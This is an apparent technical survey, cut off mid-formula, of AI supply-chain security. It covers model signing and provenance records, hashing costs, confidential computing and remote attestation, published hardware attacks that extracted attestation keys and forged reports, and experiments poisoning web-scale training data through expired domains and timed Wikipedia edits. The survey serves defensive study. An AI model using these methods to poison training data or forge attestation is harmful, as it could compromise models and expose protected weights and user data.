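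In October 2023, Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore to sign models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for this on 4 April 2025. The announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), recommends checking a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when a team picks it for an application, and when another team builds on it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format in June.

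The tool hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model doesn't change and any model format will work. Hashing file by file lets a computer process several files at once and a user check only the files they need. For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately. The signer can use a company certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, and the manifest looks the same in each case.

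NVIDIA is the main named adopter. According to CoSAI, whose paper has an NVIDIA employee among its editors, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that KServe, a widely used open-source system that downloads and runs models, checks nothing when it downloads a model from ordinary cloud storage or a hub. Operators who want signature checks there still have to add them by hand. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed building them in, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

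The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign only the weights, which leaves the templates (fixed text that surrounds each user's prompt) open to change. It acknowledges that its own attack would fail if the publisher signed the whole package and the server checked all of it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adapter (a small set of extra weights) can also change a model's behaviour without touching the main weights, and an altered tokenizer can change how the model splits up dangerous text. Servers can guard against such changes by refusing any file that the manifest doesn't list.

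Converting a model also breaks the link. A quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits, has a different hash from the original, so the original signature doesn't cover it. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) refers to this gap. Whoever makes the copy can sign a new statement that includes the original's hash, but users then have to trust them as well as the original publisher.

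### Records of how a model was made

CoSAI sorts signed claims by their content. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim reports something about the model, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the name of whoever makes it.

Many projects make provenance claims with in-toto, a framework in which whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. The project's owner signs a plan listing who may carry out each step. A checker then confirms that the right party signed each record and that the output of one step matches the input of the next, which exposes a file swapped between steps.

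SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) builds on this format. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA statement records the service that built the software, the build instructions and parameters, and the hashes of all its dependencies. The levels grade how hard the statement is to fake. At level 1, a statement exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it, so a developer can't simply write a false one on a laptop. At level 3, that service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code. Version 1.0 set these build levels in 2023. Older texts and some newer ones refer to a fourth level from an earlier draft, which required two people to review each change.

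A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and both now have fields for datasets and models. When someone finds a vulnerability in a dataset or software library, a company can search its bills of materials to find which models are affected.

| Record | Contains | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore signature | Who signed, and when | How the signer made the file |
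| in-toto records | Hashes into and out of each step, and who carried it out | Whether the step did what the signer claims |
| SLSA provenance | Build service, instructions, parameters, hashes of dependencies | Whether the inputs were any good |
| SPDX or CycloneDX bill of materials | Components, their versions and origins | Proof that the list is complete |

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that none of these shows which site delivered the file. If a publisher uploads one signed package to two sites, the signatures are identical. This hardly matters to someone who already knows the right signer, because the bytes are the same. It matters more when an automatic installer looks up a package by name and two sites offer different packages under that name.

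Provenance is weaker for models than for ordinary software because outsiders can seldom repeat the work. Anyone can rebuild most of the Debian operating system from source and compare the results. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the project reported about 96.9% of packages in one release as exactly reproducible. Training depends on random choices and hardware details, so a second run will often give different weights, and few could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model. When outsiders can't check a model by retraining it, they have to trust the machine that wrote its provenance statement.

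One remedy is to have the training platform keep the record instead of the engineer. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits the data and settings to a platform, which runs the training, hashes the files along the way and signs a bill of materials. The engineer can't secretly list a different dataset, though whoever runs the platform could. The prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on images and tables, so it's far from the scale of a language model.

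### The cost of hashing very large models

A common objection is that hashing a very large model takes too long. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) measured 3.3 seconds to hash a one-gibibyte file on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 51 minutes, a serious delay for a company that wants to start a new server whenever demand rises.

Much of that delay disappears if the server hashes the file as it arrives. Kliukovkin tested files of up to 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion weights. The largest took about 40 minutes to download. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The network in these tests delivered roughly 60 megabytes a second, far less than one processor can hash. On a network 20 times faster, hashing would become the bottleneck again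 unless several processor cores shared the work.

A check during download doesn't detect later changes to the file. To catch those, the server must check again at each load, ideally on the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that does this. It splits the weights in GPU memory into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel threads, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a conventional processor.

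The best result with a Merkle tree was 269 times faster than that processor, but it used SHA3, which the processor computes slowly. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times faster, and a data-centre GPU was up to 52 times faster. The comparison also favours the GPU because the conventional method hashed the file from start to finish, while a Merkle tree would have let the machine's 64 cores share the work. The extra memory was only 54 megabytes for a model of 8.6 gigabytes.

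Datasets pose another problem, because training jobs shuffle their examples and often combine several sources. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the data. Sentry therefore uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual examples:

L = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the examples, and "mod q" means the sum wraps around at q. Addition gives the same result in any order, and the team can add or remove an example by adding or subtracting its hash. On a set of 50,000 small images, checking took 13% of data-loading time, compared with 41% on a conventional processor.

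An attacker who can choose many examples may find changes that cancel out in the sum, so a safe sum has to be much longer than an ordinary hash. Sentry's is only twice as long as a SHA-256 hash. The sum is also incomplete until the last example has gone through, so the job can't detect a problem until it has already trained on the data.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose running a model's integrity check and its computation inside one protected area that covers both the main processor and the GPU. When a conventional processor checks a model and then passes it to the GPU, an attacker could alter the model on the way. They claim their method cuts the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

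That is plausible, since they give the speed of the link into the GPU as 32 gigabytes a second, which would deliver such a model in about three seconds. But Gan and Ghodsi's timings are firmer evidence, because Spoczynski and Melara reach their figure largely by reasoning from memory speeds, and some of their estimates are inconsistent. They allow several minutes for 100 gigabytes on a conventional processor, yet only 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes, which would take at least 250 hours at that rate. In their sample code, the loader hashes the file and then reads it from disk again, which leaves a gap like the one they want to close. The hardware protection also depends on an Intel feature that they describe as still to come.

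A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would be over 100 times as large as the largest model in the *Sentry* tests and would have to be spread across many GPUs. A Merkle tree suits this arrangement well because each GPU can hash its own part of the model. Measurements so far support hashing during download at 140 gigabytes and on the GPU at 8.6 gigabytes, and neither result gives a company much reason to skip the check.

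### What a valid signature does not prove

As NCSC-NZ warned, a valid signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before the data team signed. It also doesn't show that training went as claimed. The provenance statement lists both R and W, but no calculation connects them, so a developer could train on a secret collection of pirated books and record the root of a licensed one. Researchers have designed proofs that would expose this. In one, the developer hands over a transcript of the training run, but the checker also needs the entire training set. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Meiklejohn and colleagues found no such system that had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost. Reports signed by the hardware are more practical, but they depend on the chip.

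The signer may also be dishonest or may have been deceived. CoSAI leaves users to decide which identities to trust and to stop trusting any that has signed a false claim, though the claim may already have caused harm by then. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and SolarWinds signed the result with its own key. CoSAI wrongly cites this attack as an example of leaked signing keys. Better protection of the key would not have helped, but a record of the build might have, if the build system itself had been trustworthy.

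A signature proves that the producer released the file, which makes it harder for the producer to deny responsibility for a bad one. CoSAI therefore overreaches when it claims that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence.

Finally, the software used to run a model can change after the model is saved. Dhekne's tool records the versions of selected software packages when a team saves a model, and compares them with the versions installed on the machine before loading the model. It doesn't check other packages, and it provides no publicly verifiable proof of who made the record.

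### Stolen keys and old versions

A thief who steals a long-lived signing key can sign a malicious model that passes signature verification. The key's owner then asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Each server has to learn of the revocation from the authority's list of revoked certificates. If a server can't reach the list, it must either refuse to load models, which causes an outage, or accept a certificate that may have been revoked.

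If a trusted clock or log recorded when each model was signed, servers can keep accepting models signed before the key was stolen. Without that record, the thief could backdate a signature, and the company would have to sign every genuine model again with a new key. Spoczynski and Melara therefore list tampering with time sources as a threat, alongside stolen keys and compromised authorities.

Sigstore leaves no old key to steal, but someone who takes over the signer's account, or the training job that holds the identity, can obtain a new certificate. The log records each signature made during the takeover, but nobody can remove an entry, so the company has to tell users which signatures to reject.

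An attacker who controls the storage may not need a key. Suppose version 3 of a model has a serious flaw and the company releases version 4. The signature on version 3 remains valid because the file hasn't changed, so the attacker can deliver version 3 to a server that requests the latest release, which is called a rollback. CoSAI claims that signing completely removes the risk from a malicious distributor, but this is true only of altered files, not old ones.

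Kliukovkin's proposal deals with rollback by pinning, in which the operator writes the expected hash into the server's settings and the server rejects anything with a different hash. Someone still has to supply the right hash. A publisher can help outside users by signing a notice that names the current version and expires after a set time, such as a week. An attacker can replay an old notice only until it expires. However, the publisher must regularly use a key to sign new notices, and that key also needs protection.

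### The case for signing open models

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that openly published models face serious supply-chain risks, that attackers are already exploiting them, and that hubs should adopt signatures now. The paper promotes a tool developed by an OpenSSF group whose chair, Mihai Maruseac of Google, is a co-author. The paper also presents the most reasonable opposing view: other problems are more urgent, the software is too unsettled, and any workable solution costs too much.

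The measurements above make the objection about overhead look weak. The software has also settled somewhat, with a stable tool, a written format and one large publisher using it. It is harder to judge how urgent signing is. According to the paper, signing defends against attackers who upload a modified version of a model or tamper with it at the hub.

Most of the real cases it cites are of other kinds. ByteDance reportedly dismissed an intern for interfering with training, which happened before there was a finished model to sign. Researchers found over a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and others that imitated well-known organisations. The people who upload such models can sign them under their own names, so a signature helps only if the user knows which name to expect and checks for it.

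The paper's evidence mainly shows that attackers had opportunities to tamper with genuine models. In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let a stranger replace an organisation's models. Signing would help here because a stolen hub token doesn't give the thief the publisher's signing identity. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), which records a meeting of software-security practitioners, offers some support from outside the project. One participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author is an open problem. This shows demand for a solution, but not how often attackers exploit the gap.

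The advice to start with the hubs is the most convincing part. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires signatures, whereas Hugging Face and the Python Package Index made them optional and received few. A hub that required signatures and checked them on upload would spare users much of the work, though anyone relying on that check would still have to trust the hub.

The paper's second proposal is for a developer to publish the Merkle root of its training dataset. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the dataset, without revealing the rest. To prove absence, the developer can sort the document hashes before building the tree, then show the two adjacent hashes that the missing one would fall between. This could help to settle a copyright dispute, but only over exact copies. If the developer had trained on a copy of a book with one comma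 removed, that copy would have a different hash, and the proof that the original was absent would still be valid.

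## How hardware proves what it is running, and how that proof has been broken

A server can show a remote party which software it is running if one of its chips records the software at startup and signs the record. This lets a developer keep a model's weights encrypted everywhere except on approved servers, and lets a user check a server before sending it private data. The proof depends on secrets inside the chip. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extracted or got around those secrets on server processors from Intel and AMD.

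### Measured boot

A computer starts by running a series of programs, each of which loads the next. The firmware on the motherboard loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the operating system. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a register in a security chip. No program can write a value of its own choosing into this register. It can only ask the chip to combine a new measurement with the value already there:

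new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. If the register starts at r₀ = 0 and the three measurements are m₁, m₂ and m₃, it goes through these values:

- Firmware: r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m₁)
- Boot loader: r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)
- Operating system: r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃)

Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader. The firmware hashes the loader before running it, so the register already holds a different value, r₂′, when the intruder's code starts. The intruder may know what r₃ should be, but would have to find a measurement x for which H(r₂′ ‖ x) = r₃. With a 256-bit hash, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered loader again.

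No earlier program can measure the first one that runs, so that program is the root of trust, and manufacturers usually store it where nobody can change it. Measured boot only records what software the computer starts. A separate feature, secure boot, stops the computer from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Neither detects an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software after it has started, because the file that the computer hashed has not changed.

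### Processors and GPUs that shut out the machine's owner

Measured boot alone doesn't protect a company that rents its servers. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers, can normally read all of their memory. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), this exposes users' prompts, the model's replies and the weights.

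Trusted execution environments are meant to close this gap, and running software inside them is called confidential computing. Intel's earlier version, SGX, protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a company can move its existing software inside with few changes. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds and blocks other software from reaching that memory.

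Most of a language model's computation runs on GPUs, so they need the same protection. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with the H100, a data-centre GPU, and extended it in the later Blackwell generation. In this mode, the GPU starts in a protected state and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor. Blackwell machines with several GPUs can also encrypt traffic between the GPUs.

Sources disagree on whether model weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they are. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the GPU blocks outside access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Their account is more specific and draws on a separate analysis of NVIDIA's design. The difference matters less than it would in an ordinary server, because GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor cores and is much harder to tap than removable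 memory modules.

### Releasing a key to an approved server

In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report on the software it is running, and a distant party checks the report before trusting the machine. Suppose a developer rents servers in another company's data centre. It stores a checkpoint there under envelope encryption and runs the key service at its own site. The checkpoint's data key then reaches a server as follows:

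1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures the software in it, and that software creates a key pair whose private half never leaves the protected memory.
2. The server asks for the data key. The key service replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report containing the nonce, the measurements, its firmware version and a hash of the new public key. The GPU signs a report on its own identity, firmware and settings.
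4. The key service checks both signatures and follows the certificates up to Intel or AMD for the processor and to NVIDIA for the GPU.
5. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values, which the developer calculated in advance from the software it intended to run.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the software inside that virtual machine can decrypt it.

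The nonce prevents the provider from saving a good report, changing the software and sending the old report again. Including the public key in the report prevents the provider from getting a genuine report from an approved machine and using it to have the data key sent somewhere else.

AMD and Intel organise the signing keys differently. On AMD processors, a built-in security processor signs each report with a key unique to the chip, and a certificate chain ties that key to AMD (*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, 2026). Intel certifies a provisioning key in each machine, and that key certifies the key that signs the reports.

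If the chips work as intended, the provider's staff can copy the encrypted checkpoint or switch the server off, but they can't read the weights. But a matching measurement only identifies the software. If the serving program has a flaw that lets a customer download the weights, its measurement will still match the approved value. The narrow interfaces RAND recommends are therefore useful inside a trusted execution environment too. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list to prevent a rollback.

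The reports also leave out part of the machine. A large model runs on several GPUs connected by switches, and the provider controls the program that configures the switches. Yin and Wang tested this setup on NVIDIA's B300 and found that a customer can verify the GPUs but not the switch program or the routes it sets up. Encryption between the GPUs reduces the risk, but the customer still has to trust the provider for part of the connection.

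Hardware reports could also strengthen the provenance statements from the previous section. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes that a server with Intel TDX and an H100 sign claims about a generative model's properties. The person making the claim could not fake the result, even if they controlled the host machine. This assumes that nobody taps the memory or swaps the GPU.

### User data that the operator cannot read

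For user data, the roles are reversed. The user's device checks the server, and the operator is the party to keep out. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's attested software appears in a public transparency log, and it encrypts the request so that only such servers can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Apple says the servers keep no user data after replying and that its administrators cannot look inside them while they run. A relay operated by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server.

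Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and uses remote attestation and encryption to connect a user's device to a protected environment.

In both services, the company that operates the servers also designed the AI hardware and vouches for much of it. A customer who rents an Intel server from a cloud provider can at least rely on Intel, which doesn't run the data centre, to vouch for the chip. Apple's users rely on Apple not to certify a server that misreports what it is running. The public log and the published software make cheating harder to hide, but they can't show that every certified chip matches the published design.

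### What confidential mode costs on a GPU

Confidential mode barely slows down a GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from sending commands and data over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on eight requests at once, the processor sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens. That added about 2.2 milliseconds per round, which accounts for nearly all of the increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

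Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands and sending them as one. In a test that imitated a language model, this cut the time in confidential mode from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal time. The measured loss on real models therefore varies widely. The H100 figures below come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a Mozilla company. All the tests used Intel TDX on the processor side.

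| Source | GPUs | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 new requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 new requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard software | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
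| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long replies | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long replies | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, short replies | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training in-house models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 10 to 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300s | Several serving workloads | 13 to 27% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the gap in speed by the slower confidential speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as the other papers do. They also report that the wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen, but this test overloaded the server. It received 10 Mistral requests a second and, judging by another test in the paper, could complete only about 1.5. The average user would have waited more than four and a half minutes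 even without encryption, so the increase mostly reflects a longer queue. When the researchers kept the number of open requests constant, typical response times rose by 12 to 16% for Mistral and about 9% for Qwen, excluding one load at which only the confidential server had reached its limit.

Yin and Wang show that much of the speed lost in confidential mode comes from software designed for ordinary GPUs. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one type of workload. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion weights, took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for confidential mode.

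Yin and Wang's main results are less certain because they come from single runs during a limited period of access to the machine, while Asad and Grunseid repeated their main serving test five times in each mode. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which develops confidential computing software, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both pairs have a commercial interest in showing that the performance loss is manageable. An operator might lose a third of a GPU's output by turning on confidential mode without adjusting the software, but only a few per cent after adjusting it carefully.

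Training is harder to speed up this way, because the slowdown comes from GPUs exchanging encrypted data with one another. For a run that would normally cost $100 million, a 10 to 13% loss of speed adds at least $11 million in computing costs. The tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, whereas frontier training uses many machines, and Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between machines to be harder to protect. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

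### Laboratory attacks, 2024 to 2026

Four of the five attacks below exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. Intel's SGX for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, and Intel dropped some of the earlier safeguards to make that practical, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Someone who can watch the memory may learn to recognise certain values without decrypting them. The processor may also accept an old encrypted value that someone has put back, because nothing in the value shows that it is out of date.

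| Attack | Made public | Protection affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | A false measurement for a virtual machine with a backdoor |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory, false SEV-SNP reports |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An attestation key |
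| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Software only | The secret behind a chip's attestation keys |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory modules. SecurityWeek reports the cost of BadRAM, and Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments, reports the costs of Battering RAM and WireTap.

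**BadRAM.** Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) showed that a module with a false description could make two addresses lead to the same memory cell. AMD's access rules guarded one address but not the other. Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains that an attacker could therefore start a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replace its attestation measurement with that of a clean one. The key service in the example above would then find the expected value at step 5.

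The attacker needs physical access to the server once and can do the rest remotely. Some modules may let the attacker do the first step remotely too, according to Kaspersky. AMD released firmware that detects such modules on its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors, and Intel's TDX appeared to have a similar check already.

AMD's fix for BadRAM checks the memory when the server starts. Battering RAM gets around this check with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The interposer behaves normally during the check and redirects addresses afterwards. This let the researchers read and change protected memory at will on Intel's SGX, and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

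Intel had anticipated the danger that two addresses could reach the same memory cell. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes a marker bit in memory that prevents an unprotected program from reading protected data this way. The interposer still gave the researchers full access. According to KU Leuven (2025), the university where some of them work, maintenance staff or a state agency with access to the server could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

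In the **WireTap** attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer that reads memory traffic without changing it. They extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that someone with this key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware.

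In **TEE.fail**, Chuang and colleagues at the same universities extended the method to DDR5 memory, and so to TDX and the newest server processors. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already shown that someone watching an SGX processor's memory could learn confidential data. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000.

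Researchers extracted the provisioning key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a TDX or SGX report with any contents, for software running without protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes one forged report that contained meaningless measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

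NVIDIA's GPU protection failed as a result. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, so AI software running outside any protected environment passed NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need to extract a key from the GPU, because the forged processor report hid that the two chips were in different machines. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, a tool from Phala, where Yin and Wang work.

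On AMD's newest processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory module. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack also requires control of the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier's post and about 15 according to the forum post.

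*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes **BadFuse**, an attack that needs no device in the server. It uses flaws in AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) to run the attacker's code on the built-in security processor and extract the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Each firmware version has a different key, so that a report also proves which version is installed. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for the latest version and sign reports that falsely show the chip as fully updated. An update can't fully repair a chip whose seed has been stolen, because the seed is permanent.

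### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not treat the interposer attacks as faults they need to fix. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to a news report carried by Wombatech (2025). Intel has told researchers that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

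The manufacturers have a reasonable case, within limits, because an attacker has to get into a data centre, open a server and fit a device to a memory module. A remote hacker can't do this, and neither can another customer on the same machine. Trusted execution environments still hinder both, as well as an administrator who can log in to the server but can't touch it. The cloud provider's locks and guards are supposed to stop everyone else.

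This defence is weakest against the cloud provider itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that these products were marketed as a way to "lock out the cloud provider". A provider has physical access to its own servers and controls their operating systems, so it would meet both conditions for TEE.fail. Even if the company is honest, one technician who holds a grudge or takes foreign money might be able to carry out the attack.

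Extracted keys also let an attacker target a data centre without entering it. Suppose a developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel chip with up-to-date firmware. A thief could buy a server of the same type, extract its provisioning key at home, and use it to sign a report that appears to come from an approved machine. Guarding the servers therefore protects the weights only if the key service checks that each report comes from a guarded server.

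The thief also needs the encrypted checkpoint, which a dishonest provider already has on its disks. With a forged report, the provider could obtain the data key and decrypt the weights on its own equipment. The developer's limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't help, because only a 32-byte key would leave the developer's network. The developer's log would show one more server receiving a key, as it does whenever a new server starts.

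The consequences also depend on what the developer is protecting. An attacker who taps a server that handles private conversations can read only those that pass through it while the tap is in place, but one who steals the model's weights once still has them after the developer revokes the stolen attestation key.

The manufacturers are entitled to limit what they promise, but a developer can't then cite confidential computing as a reason to place valuable weights with a provider it doesn't trust. The guidance from NSA and its partners, published five months before TEE.fail, describes secure enclaves as keeping information "protected and unaltered during computations". That description now holds only if somebody also controls physical access to the server.

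### Tying reports to known machines

A key service that accepts reports only from named machines can reject a report signed with a key from a thief's own server. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors known to be in secure places, or checking that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. Several blockchain projects began to adopt these measures after the researchers disclosed the attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a general version, in which an organisation endorses the machines it looks after and a verifier checks this endorsement along with the manufacturer's certificate.

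Such a list has to come from outside the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation identifies the GPU and measures its firmware but contains nothing about where the machine is. Whoever draws up the list must therefore know where each processor is, keep the list current as machines move, and remove any server that someone may have opened.

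A developer that rents servers would have to get much of this information from the provider, which brings back some of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. The list stops an outsider who uses a server they bought, but it doesn't stop a technician who attaches a device to a listed server. Ordinary servers, unlike tamper-resistant HSMs, are built so that staff can replace their memory in minutes, so the developer could ask for locked racks, cameras and a second person present whenever someone opens a server.

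A lasting fix would be a memory encryption engine that produces different ciphertext at every write. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's SGX for personal computers had this property and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026. A new design would protect only new processors, so a developer would have to replace its existing servers to benefit.

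## Experiments in altering training data and stored weights

A hash or signature can expose a change made after someone computed it, but not one made earlier. Researchers have studied both cases by buying web domains that datasets point to, training models on poisoned text, editing a finished model and flipping single bits in a GPU's memory.

### Buying part of a dataset

Publishers of many large image datasets release only an index of web addresses with a caption for each image. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries, and the images it lists take up several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves.

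The publisher and a later user may therefore receive different images from the same address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called the resulting attack split-view poisoning. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, it lapses and anyone can buy it. The buyer then controls every image that the index lists under that domain, but not the captions, which are part of the index.

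Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the minimum share ranged from 0.01% to 0.61% depending on the dataset, according to the paper's table, though its text gives slightly higher figures. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

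The researchers also checked whether people still download these datasets. They bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests without returning any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical," researchers tested the effect of replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, then training a model that matches images with text. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those images for $1,000. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset. Domains hosting 40 times as many images could be bought for $60, but the attacker needs images with suitable captions, which the cheapest domains may not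 have.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Frontrunning, the second attack in the paper, requires only brief control of a page. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead offers them periodic copies, called snapshots. At the time of the study, Wikipedia's software copied the English articles twice a month in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. If the attacker edits the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers soon undo it on the live site.

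Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of such edits would succeed. For each article, they calculated the chance of success as

s = (1 − p) × b

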